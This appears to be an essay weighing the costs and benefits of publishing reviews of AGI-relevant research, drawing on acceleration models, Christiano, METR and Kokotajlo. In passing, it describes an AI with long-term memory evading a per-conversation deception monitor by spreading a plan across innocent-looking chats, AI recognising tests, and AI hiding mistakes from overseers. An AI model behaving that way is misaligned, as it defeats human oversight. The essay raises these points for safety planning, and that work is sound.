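A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ corresponds to e, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates for three areas of AI research and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Setting e to 1.40 changes the example's result from 1.1 days to 3.1 days.

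That is probably too high. The estimates cover years when computing power was growing quickly along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware. They also measure research labour by counting published authors, which is a poor guide to how much work companies do.

Estimating e from spending gives a lower figure. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, 1 percent more of any input raises total research effort by 1 percent multiplied by that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If progress rises in proportion to total effort, e is about 0.33 and the example gives 0.7 days. So the 0.5 in the example is a reasonable guess, but the true value could be well above or below it.

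The biggest limit on e may be computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If all of a company's chips are busy, an engineer who wants to test a method from the list has to take chips from someone else's experiment. In the extreme case, every experiment needs a fixed amount of computing and only chips are in short supply, so adding engineers achieves nothing and e is zero. If engineers can replace some experiments with harder thinking, e is higher.

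Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether researchers and computing power can replace each other. In their basic model, they largely could. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, progress instead required both. The same data can therefore support either a high or a low value of e.

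How far redirected researchers could bring AGI forward depends heavily on whether small experiments predict how large systems behave. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If such predictions work for most new methods, engineers can test those methods with little computing power, and a shortage of chips matters less.

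Extra researchers may also repeat each other's work, and a popular list could make this worse. Suppose 20 engineers at 20 companies read about the same neglected method, and their employers keep the results secret. They might run nearly the same experiment 20 times. If the field gains only as much as it would from two independent researchers, D falls from 1.1 days to about two and a half hours. A review that reports which methods have already failed could instead save people from repeating those failures.

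Even a good idea takes a lot of work to turn into a result. Some safety researchers argue that most capabilities work is running experiments to test ideas. A review can shorten the search for ideas, but not the testing. If the search takes up 5 percent of a six-month project and a review makes it unnecessary, the project ends about nine days sooner. The engineer becomes about 5 percent more productive, so q is only about 0.05.

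The same limit applies to any tool that speeds up one part of research. Anthropic reported that its engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses why such an increase need not speed up research by the same amount. If an engineer spends half of a project writing code and that half becomes eight times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

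Progress on one sub-problem may also do little to improve the whole system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that depends on two processes, each using half of the computing power. Doubling the efficiency of one cuts the total computing power needed by a quarter. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, the system would only be twice as efficient as before. Similarly, a review that leads researchers to work on long-term memory could do little to bring AGI forward if AGI also needs faster learning and nobody has solved that.

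### One decisive insight

An average can be misleading if most of a list's expected effect comes from a small chance that one reader finds an idea the whole field needs. The transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most language models since, was such an idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The paper estimates that the transformer's advantage was about 77 times at the amounts of computing power researchers were using in 2017, when it was introduced.

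By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality to a third each year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain equals about four years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

A list that helped someone find the next transformer would bring AGI forward by at most the time until somebody else found the same idea, rather than by four years. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback, thinks this time is often short. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he notes that people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step in writing, several times within two months of GPT-3's release. It didn't spread widely at first, partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and partly because the technique didn't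 yet work very well.

Suppose a list has a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a decisive insight that brings AGI forward by 180 days, and otherwise has no effect. Its expected effect is 0.9 days, nearly the same as in the example with 20 redirected researchers. But if the list does lead to that insight, the world loses half a year of preparation. Counting likely readers wouldn't reveal that risk, so the researcher would have to judge whether any of the 50 papers might contain an idea as important as the transformer.

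It is hard to judge how important a new method is without a lot of computing power. The transformer's advantage, for example, was much smaller in smaller experiments, so someone who had tested it only at that scale could have listed it as one promising method among many. For the same reason, a reader is less likely to recognise the next such idea on a review's list.

### When a day gained now is lost later

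Bringing progress forward can also slow it down later. Christiano made this argument about language model agents in 2023, when companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were investing only millions in agents, he reasoned, there could be a large overhang of easy improvements, which he called "dry tinder". Once agents became valuable, companies would invest heavily and make all these improvements quickly. Making some of them earlier would leave fewer for then, so progress would be slower at that point.

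Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. The clawback, c, is the share of the speedup that is lost this way. The formula for D doesn't include it, so if c is 0.5, the 1.1 days in the example shrink to about 0.55 by the time AGI arrives.

He also thought a later day was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023. He expected many more people to work on AI risk once the systems were more dangerous, and they would be able to study real failures in the lab. Governments would also have stronger reasons to act. If v is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net value of speeding up progress is:

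net value = D × (c × v − 1)

The world loses D days now and gets back c × D days later, each worth v times as much. With Christiano's central figures, c × v is exactly 1, so the net value is zero. In the 1.1-day example, other values give different answers:

| Clawback c | Value of a later day v | Net value, in days at today's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1.1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
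| 0.9 | 2 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | +1.1 |

Christiano described agents as an unusually favourable case and expected better agents to increase investment in AI generally. He didn't conclude that people should speed up AI, and he strongly discouraged speeding up agents as a way to improve safety. He estimated the benefits of sharing information in a separate argument.

Christiano's figure for clawback can't apply to all AI research. He reasoned that the average clawback is zero, because if everything that drives AI progress moved forward by a day, AGI would arrive exactly one day sooner. Clawback tends to be positive in neglected areas, because they have the most room to grow later. It tends to be negative in areas that already get a lot of investment, which means an early gain grows over time. Christiano thought clawback was probably positive for all software research and well below zero for improvements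 in the quality and supply of computing hardware.

### Does momentum compound?

Some people say that faster progress now leads to even faster progress later. Christiano had heard this view but had not seen anyone set out the argument for it, and he thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways momentum could work. Better AI earns more money, which companies can spend on chips and data to build still better AI. Better AI can also do more of the research. If momentum made the clawback −0.5, the list in the example would bring AGI forward by about 1.6 days instead of 1.1. If later days were worth twice as much, the net value would be about −2.2 days.

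The equation from Chan and colleagues helps show when an early gain lasts. Suppose research effort depends only on human hiring, which continues at the same pace whatever AI can do. A one-off improvement then makes the next ones harder to find. If β is 1.01 and software becomes three times as efficient each year, only about a third of the head start remains after one year and about 4 percent after three, so the clawback is close to 1.

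Now suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in step with software quality. A company whose software is a day ahead then also has a day's lead in research effort. Its lead stays at one day until AGI arrives, even if progress keeps speeding up, so the clawback is zero. For AGI to arrive more than a day sooner, the early gain would also have to bring in something extra, such as money from investors who would otherwise have waited.

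AI research in 2026 is somewhere between these two cases, which is one reason to think Christiano's figure of 0.5 is now too high. Agents are no longer neglected either. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. By Christiano's reasoning, the clawback from improving agents has probably fallen and may now be negative. The clawback could still be well above zero for a neglected method, the kind a good review would be most likely to find.

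The value of a later day relative to a day now has probably fallen too. Christiano was comparing 2023 with a future in which researchers could study powerful AI directly, which they can now partly do. If AGI is only a year away, there is also less time to regain lost days. If c is 0.2 and v is 1.5, the 1.1-day gain has a net value of about −0.8 days. These numbers are guesses, as his were, but they make it harder to argue that speeding up progress now does no net harm.

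Christiano considered one more reason to value later time, that AI systems would be doing much of the thinking by then. He concluded that this cancels out, because it also makes lost time harder to get back.

### When AI systems do the research

AI already does a substantial part of the research at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

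They stress that this is a much bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. If e is 0.5, research labour has to grow about 2.9-fold to make progress 1.7 times as fast. In a field of 10,000 people, that would be like adding 19,000 researchers. Twenty people working without AI would be a much smaller share of total research labour, and D would fall from 1.1 days to about 9 hours. If they used AI as much as everyone else, their share would stay the same.

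Anthropic hid most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That information was unpublished detail about Anthropic's own work, which a review of public papers wouldn't contain.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharp drop in returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. This is some evidence that a shortage of computing power has not yet pushed e close to zero, but readers can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

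The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. AGI has to do nearly all cognitive tasks, so progress toward it may not have sped up as much as progress in those two areas.

Progress could speed up much more if AI improved fast enough to keep accelerating its own development. Forethought explains this with a simplified model in which AI systems write research papers, and enough papers double the number of systems that can run on the same chips. One system writes one paper a month, and the first doubling needs two papers, so it takes two months. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two systems take three months to write them, and progress slows down. If it needs only three papers, they take a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Progress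 keeps accelerating as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before.

Nobody knows which case applies to real AI research. Progress keeps accelerating only if software doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 software doublings for three areas of AI research, but the uncertainty range extends below 1 in two of them. Forethought estimates between 0.5 and 2 doublings if the supply of hardware is fixed.

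Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration only if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimated that the actual figure had been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, but thought it was increasing. Even if it reaches the threshold, a day gained beforehand would bring AGI forward by only about a day unless it also attracted extra resources.

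People who read the list will have less influence as AI takes over more of the work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. They also estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million expert-level AI researchers, because it can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. Even if only 2 million of them worked on capabilities, redirecting 20 people would bring AGI forward by about 8 minutes in the original example.

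However, AI agents can read the list too, and a company can give all its agents the same instructions at once, so only one employee needs to notice the review. Suppose one company's agents do a quarter of the field's research, and adding the review to their instructions makes them 1 percent more productive. This increases the field's research labour by 0.25 percent, slightly more than the 20 people in the original example did. With H at 1,095 and e at 0.5, AGI arrives about 1.4 days sooner.

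A review written by a person would help agents most if they were bad at choosing what to work on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. But the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. The models designed new tests of AI capabilities, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

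Companies find it hard to train AI to choose research directions, because it can take months to learn whether a choice was right. Someone skilled at compiling literature reviews could therefore help them choose. This advantage over AI may not last, since Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

If AI makes research labour plentiful, computing power for experiments could become the main constraint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges this possibility but leaves it out of its model of automated research. A company whose agents can propose a thousand experiments a day but has chips to run only ten must choose them well. A review that helped it avoid methods that don't work would save computing power as well as labour, and the formula for D doesn't count the computing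 power saved. But such agents can also read the 50 papers without being told to, along with thousands of others the researcher left out.

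## What is lost when reviews are withheld

Withholding the list of 50 papers would keep it from some people who would have used it to make AI safer. If withholding it did no harm, the researcher could keep it private to avoid bringing AGI forward by even an hour.

### Who uses a review of AGI progress?

Safety researchers use reviews to choose problems. Suppose a researcher is building a monitor that checks an AI system's conversations one at a time for signs of deception. A system with good long-term memory could spread a plan across many conversations, each of which looks innocent. A researcher who doesn't know that several memory methods have started to work might spend a year on a monitor that is obsolete when it comes out, instead of designing it differently from the start.

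Some safety researchers also think that understanding how the best capabilities researchers expect to reach AGI is extremely valuable, even for people who disagree with those researchers. They worry that secrecy creates bad habits, because people who are afraid of publishing something dangerous may stop thinking about capabilities at all and then understand less about the systems they want to make safe.

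Forecasters use reviews to estimate when AI will reach new abilities, and governments use them to decide what to regulate. For example, regulators need to know whether algorithms are improving, because a rule that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power will miss dangerous ones if better algorithms produce the same abilities with less. Journalists and academics use reviews to check companies' claims. If a company says that a risk is decades away, an outsider who doesn't know the research can't tell whether to believe it.

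Governments value such reviews enough to commission one. The British government set up the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the roughly 100 experts who write it, and about 30 countries support the work. The report covers what AI can do as well as its risks, so it includes some of the information that critics of AGI reviews would prefer to withhold.

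The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. Writing had ended in early December, and a few weeks later OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, that did far better than its predecessors on hard tests of mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, had to add a note about the results. Later that year the team began to publish shorter updates between editions.

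We can't infer much about the list of 50 papers from the governments' decision, though, because the International AI Safety Report explains to officials what AI can do, while the list would point engineers to methods for improving AI.

AI tools reduce both the harm from publishing a review and the loss from withholding one. A safety researcher can ask an AI tool for a survey of memory methods and check it against the papers. An official without technical training may not know what to ask for or how to spot a mistake, so officials would probably lose more than researchers if a good human-written review were withheld.

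### Why leading laboratories may learn least

People at the leading AI companies probably learn less from a review than any of these readers do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a company typically has a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. A review of public work may therefore describe abilities that the company's own systems have had for months.

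*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain most from a publication because they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For most of the 50 papers, engineers at a leading company are above this zone and a hobbyist with one computer is below it. University safety researchers and companies a year or so behind the leaders are in it.

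Those companies could do harm with the list. But if one of them catches up by three months, AGI arrives sooner only if that company overtakes the leaders or frightens them into moving faster. AI agents also increase the number of people who could use the list, because people who couldn't have programmed a method themselves can now ask an agent to do it.

A review could still matter at a leading company if it changed an executive's mind. Google's leaders, for example, seem to have underestimated large models before GPT-3.

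### Christiano's guess about benefits and costs

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. He had in mind mainly evaluations, including tests for AI agents, their results, and descriptions of what the agents did well or badly, not literature reviews. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals, the group that became METR.

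Christiano thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could cut the risk by tens of percent. If it cut the risk by 30 percent, the harm from acceleration would be 3 to 6 percent by his ratio.

Christiano expected much of the benefit to come from AI developers taking better precautions. A company decides how well to protect a model by estimating what a thief could do with it, so a company that underestimates its model will protect it badly. A developer may also wrongly believe that its AI can't tell a test from real use, and then trust the results of a test that the AI recognized. Governments would benefit too, because Christiano expected them to act mainly on information about what AI can do, unless it first causes some dramatic accident.

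He accepted that sharing information can speed up AI, because investors may learn that AI is better than they thought and researchers may learn what to fix. Apart from clawback, he gave several reasons for expecting a small effect:

- The people most eager to build larger models are already short of chips, money and trained staff, so making more people eager adds less and less. Government policy depends more on whether people agree about the facts.
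- People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what they can do, so written information mostly helps everyone else.
- Recent progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models, which developers could build without a detailed picture of what existing ones could do.
- So many things affect the pace of AI that most of them can't have a huge effect. If people blame five different causes for 30 percent of the pace each, they have explained 150 percent of it.

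Christiano helped start ARC Evals, and he admitted that it might look suspicious that all his arguments favoured sharing. He explained that he had supported the project because he already believed in these benefits. This is fair, but it doesn't make the ratio more exact.

The ratio has probably changed since 2023. Christiano expected information to matter most over the next few years, while AI could still surprise people. He thought AI's dangers would become clearer with time. By his reasoning, one more set of test results now changes fewer minds.

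A list of technical papers would also have a lower ratio of benefit to harm than an evaluation. An official who can understand an evaluation's results may get nothing from a list of 50 papers. Suppose an evaluation does 7 units of good and 1 unit of harm. A list that did a tenth as much good and just as much harm would do more harm than good (1 versus 0.7). If it did only half as much harm, it would do more good than harm (0.7 versus 0.5). A progress tracker that explains its results in plain language is much closer than such a list to what Christiano wanted people to share.

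### The argument from field sizes

Some safety researchers want their colleagues to say almost nothing about AI research in public. They think the important question is whether safety research succeeds before capabilities research does. On this view, a publication that helps safety can still be harmful if it helps capabilities more:

change in safety margin = S − D

S is how many days sooner the publication makes safety methods ready, and D is how many days sooner it makes AGI arrive.

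Other safety researchers answer that, by their estimate, more than ten times as many people work directly on capabilities as on safety. If people in both fields are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would speed up capabilities research by less than 10 percent. If safety researchers instead stopped publishing and became half as productive as a result, safety research would slow down by 50 percent.

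The 50 percent figure is only an assumption, but withholding research could be a mistake even if the true figure is much lower. If publishing safety research speeds up capabilities research by 1 percent, and withholding it slows safety research by 5 percent, safety still loses more than it gains from withholding.

Delaying AGI also helps less if safety researchers can't use the time well. Suppose AGI is 36 months away and withholding reviews delays it by one month. If safety researchers work at half speed for those 37 months, they do only 18.5 months' worth of work.

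Supporters of withholding reviews reply that safety research sometimes helps capabilities far more than the number of safety researchers would suggest. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, and OpenAI used it to turn a model that only continued text into a product that millions of people wanted.

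The researchers who argued from field sizes doubt that this example shows much. They accept that some people who worried about safety may have sped up AI a lot, but think those people did so by working on capabilities directly. For the reply to hold in general, safety research would have to be better at making AI capable and profitable than research with that aim.

RLHF is hard to judge because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI might have trained its model to imitate good answers written by people, and released a slightly worse product at about the same time. RLHF was also a new method, so it is better evidence about the risks of publishing safety research than about the risks of reviewing it.

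People who favour withholding reviews also reply that safety research has more steps that people must do in order, so extra labour speeds it up less. Suppose a review adds 0.2 percent to research labour in both fields, and each has three years of work left. If 1 percent more labour speeds up capabilities research by 0.5 percent but safety research by only 0.2 percent, AGI arrives about 1.1 days sooner and safety methods are ready about 0.4 days sooner, so the safety margin shrinks by about 0.7 days. Nobody has measured whether the two fields differ this much.

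The argument from field sizes also depends on who reads the review. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and the review saves each reader two weeks. If 100 people from each field read it, both fields save the same amount of time, but that time is ten times as large a share of the safety field's work. If 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers read it, the shares are equal. The review therefore helps safety proportionally more if safety researchers make up more than one in 11 of the readers from the two fields. They probably do on an AI safety forum, but may not on a popular technology site.

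### Forecasts that were too slow

If withholding reviews leaves people less informed about AI, they may be even less ready for it than they are now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

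Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress. In March 2025 he calculated that if trends continued, AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September.

These results fit the idea that outsiders have the most to learn. But superforecasters could already read the public papers, so a shortage of reviews may not explain their mistakes. They may have read the evidence and doubted that progress could be so fast. Company leaders may have done better because they had seen unreleased systems, or because they are always optimistic and this time their forecasts were nearly right.

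Some well-informed forecasters have overestimated the speed of AI progress. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that, on the measures they could quantify, AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. Their preliminary analysis of later data raised this to about 75 percent. At those speeds, two years of events in the scenario would take 32 to 37 months.

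Better forecasts help only if people act differently because of them. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI but was giving his own views, doubted that people often would in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022). He thought that research on when AGI will arrive had already provided its main benefit by showing that AGI this century is a serious possibility, and that people who still weren't persuaded would probably ignore more evidence of the same kind.

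Brundage also argued that forecasts are hard to act on. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images, but knowing this didn't help them prepare much. They still had to study each system when it appeared, and they couldn't have predicted some of the risks. In about ten years of work on AI policy, he had seen few cases where a more confident forecast would have made much difference.

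He thought most useful actions are the same whether AGI is close or fairly distant. Governments need competent staff and serious regulation, and companies need better ways to assess risks. He made an exception for extreme differences, such as one year versus 100 years.

Other critics think forecasts can make people's decisions worse. Someone may drop a good project because it wouldn't peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one. The original project could have done some good before 2029, and a lot more if AGI came later than expected.

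Brundage's argument has weakened as forecast timelines have shortened. Lifland and colleagues think AI may be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. A student choosing between a six-month safety project and a four-year one has good reason to care whether they are right.

A review can also be useful without giving dates. The researcher building a monitor needs to know that long-term memory is improving, because this changes what the monitor has to do. Brundage's doubts apply much less to that kind of information.

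### OpenAI's record of pretraining

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a previously unpublished record of how well the company's models had learned to predict text during pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. He admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

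Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives the correct piece a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which they also call the loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

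Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct piece of text, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for all n pieces. A lower loss means better predictions.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

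People disagree about what this means. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that public information explains most of the jump. OpenAI had struggled for two years to build larger pretrained models, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed those problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, and then used computing power that had become available in the meantime.

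If gw is right, the rapid fall is partly a one-off and should slow down, but if AI is now doing research that speeds up pretraining, the fall could continue. A government would want to know which is true, because it would have far less time to prepare in the second case.

The data may also be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI used little test data. It also notes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models had improved enormously in that time through later stages of training, so anyone looking only at the loss would have missed most of the progress.

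OpenAI's record contains new data, so it isn't a literature review. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham did what the makers of a progress tracker do, and gw combined public information much as a reviewer would. OpenAI's rivals could easily have fitted the same lines to the data once it was public. If METR had withheld its analysis, officials and journalists would have lost more than those rivals would have.

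The release also encouraged Anthropic to publish its own loss curve twelve days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that AI companies rarely share this kind of information and that Anthropic was "responding in kind".

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss. A company would promise not to pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan is keen to work on shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but says a full system of limits would have to make up for several drawbacks. The benefit of publishing the data therefore depends on whether companies agree on limits and keep to them.

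Meanwhile, rivals may have learned that pretraining was improving quickly again and moved chips and staff into it. The record wouldn't show how OpenAI had made the improvements, but rivals might try harder to find out.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, studies whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. The answer depends partly on how companies measure improvements, because some methods, like the transformer, help large models much more than small ones. Davidson has to guess how companies measure them, and he asks them to publish the data. A review of public papers couldn't answer his question, but it could show officials which data to ask for.

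### The case against developing AGI in secret

Kokotajlo once thought that openness about AGI was dangerous because it would make rivals race harder, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. In his post for AI Futures Project, he argues that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn what American companies are doing even if the American public does not. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

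He expects that without new rules, a company will keep its first AGI secret for months while using it to build more powerful systems. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. If they made a mistake, the AI might try to hide it. Even if they made none, they would have more power than any small group has ever had.

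Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the newest systems can do and outside scientists to study them, but he doesn't want companies to release the models to everyone. He estimates that this openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking companies' safety arguments and looking for dangerous behaviour.

Some people ask whether Kokotajlo's argument works for rivals within the United States, since American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Also, a company that is already working as hard as possible can still go faster if it learns something useful. Anthropic evidently believes this, because it removed details from METR's assessment that it thought could speed up other developers. Kokotajlo's argument is more convincing for information about what AI can do than about how to build it.

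He was writing about what companies know and the public doesn't, which no review of public papers could reveal. But outside scientists would need to know the existing research before they could judge a company's safety arguments. If 10,000 of them got access to a new system, and a good review saved each one a week of searching, it would save roughly 200 years of work in total.

### Software bugs and faster AI

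Supporters of openness in AI often borrow an argument from computer security. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually warn its maker and later tell the public. Publishing the flaw helps people fix it, and hackers might have found it anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe set out when this argument works. On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, and whether they could use it. For defenders, they ask the same questions and three more:

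- How many more people will look for a solution?
- Does a good solution exist?
- How hard is it to get everyone to adopt the solution?

Programmers can often fix a software bug completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with the key to one room could work out the master key for the whole building. The only complete solution was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world.

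Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse is often more like the locks. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice, and software that detected fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help attackers more than defenders in a significant share of cases. They leave out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, so they don't conclude that researchers should withhold every paper that helps attackers more.

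Their framework is mainly about deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to accidents. There, the attackers become people who use a technology carelessly or care more about other goals, and the main solution is to fix the technology itself. This is much closer to the worry about AGI reviews. It also shows how far that worry is from a software bug:

| | A software bug | Faster progress toward AGI |
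|---|---|---|
| What would fix the problem? | A change to one program | Safety methods for systems that nobody has built yet |
| How long would the fix take? | Often a few weeks | Unknown, perhaps years |
| Does publishing tell defenders what to fix? | Yes, exactly | Only in part |
| Who has to adopt the fix? | Users, often through automatic updates | Every company close to AGI, even if the fix slows it down |

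When someone publishes a security bug, defenders can win the short race to fix it before hackers exploit it, and the information is useless to hackers once users have the fix. A better way to give AI memory stays useful to developers until AGI arrives, so publishing it doesn't start a similar race. Safety researchers may learn from a review that memory will soon be a problem, but they then have to invent a solution, which could take longer than it takes developers to use the method.

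In some ways, AGI is easier to defend against than faked voices. Perhaps a dozen companies would have to adopt a new safety method, while billions of people would have to stop trusting voices on the phone. Unlike hackers, AI developers would also be harmed by a disaster they caused. If a review convinces a company's leaders that AGI is close, they might race harder to build it, or they might spend more on safety.

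Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same research. They want researchers to ask which decision the whole field should adopt. Suppose 12 similar lists together bring AGI forward by five days, but removing any one of them would delay it by only an hour. A compiler who considers only that hour will publish, and so will the other 11. But if all 12 withhold their lists, safety researchers and officials lose them too. Considering the whole field means counting the larger combined harm and benefit of all 12 lists, and the right decision still depends on whether they would help safety researchers and officials more than they help developers.

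## How researchers decide what to release and to whom

Many AI researchers have had to decide whether to publish a paper, model or test result that might do harm, though few people face that decision about an AGI review. These researchers' choices, and the arguments about them, suggest options for the researcher with the list of 50 papers besides posting it or keeping it private.

### What researchers say they would share

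*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The team emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 373 answered a question about pre-publication review, in which colleagues seriously discuss a paper's ethical implications before it comes out. Twenty percent strongly agreed that research institutions should practise it, 39 percent somewhat agreed, 19 percent somewhat disagreed, 14 percent strongly disagreed and 6 percent didn't know.

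OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared malicious use, and it held back the full version for eight months.

Most of the researchers also wanted their field to stay open. Eighty-four percent said that researchers must always share high-level descriptions of their methods, but only 22 percent said the same of trained models. A literature review consists largely of such descriptions, so it is close to what they most wanted people to share.

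People who support checking papers for harm may not have AGI in mind. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. It covers researchers' worries about AI, not their views on publishing. About 11 percent named malicious use as their single biggest worry and 9 percent named misinformation, but only 3 percent named risks to human existence. A typical colleague checking an AGI review for harm might therefore look for content that could help with fraud or fake news and not consider whether the review could speed up AGI, so the compiler would have to ask about that directly.

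Both surveys had low response rates (17 percent and about 8 percent), so they may not represent the whole field.

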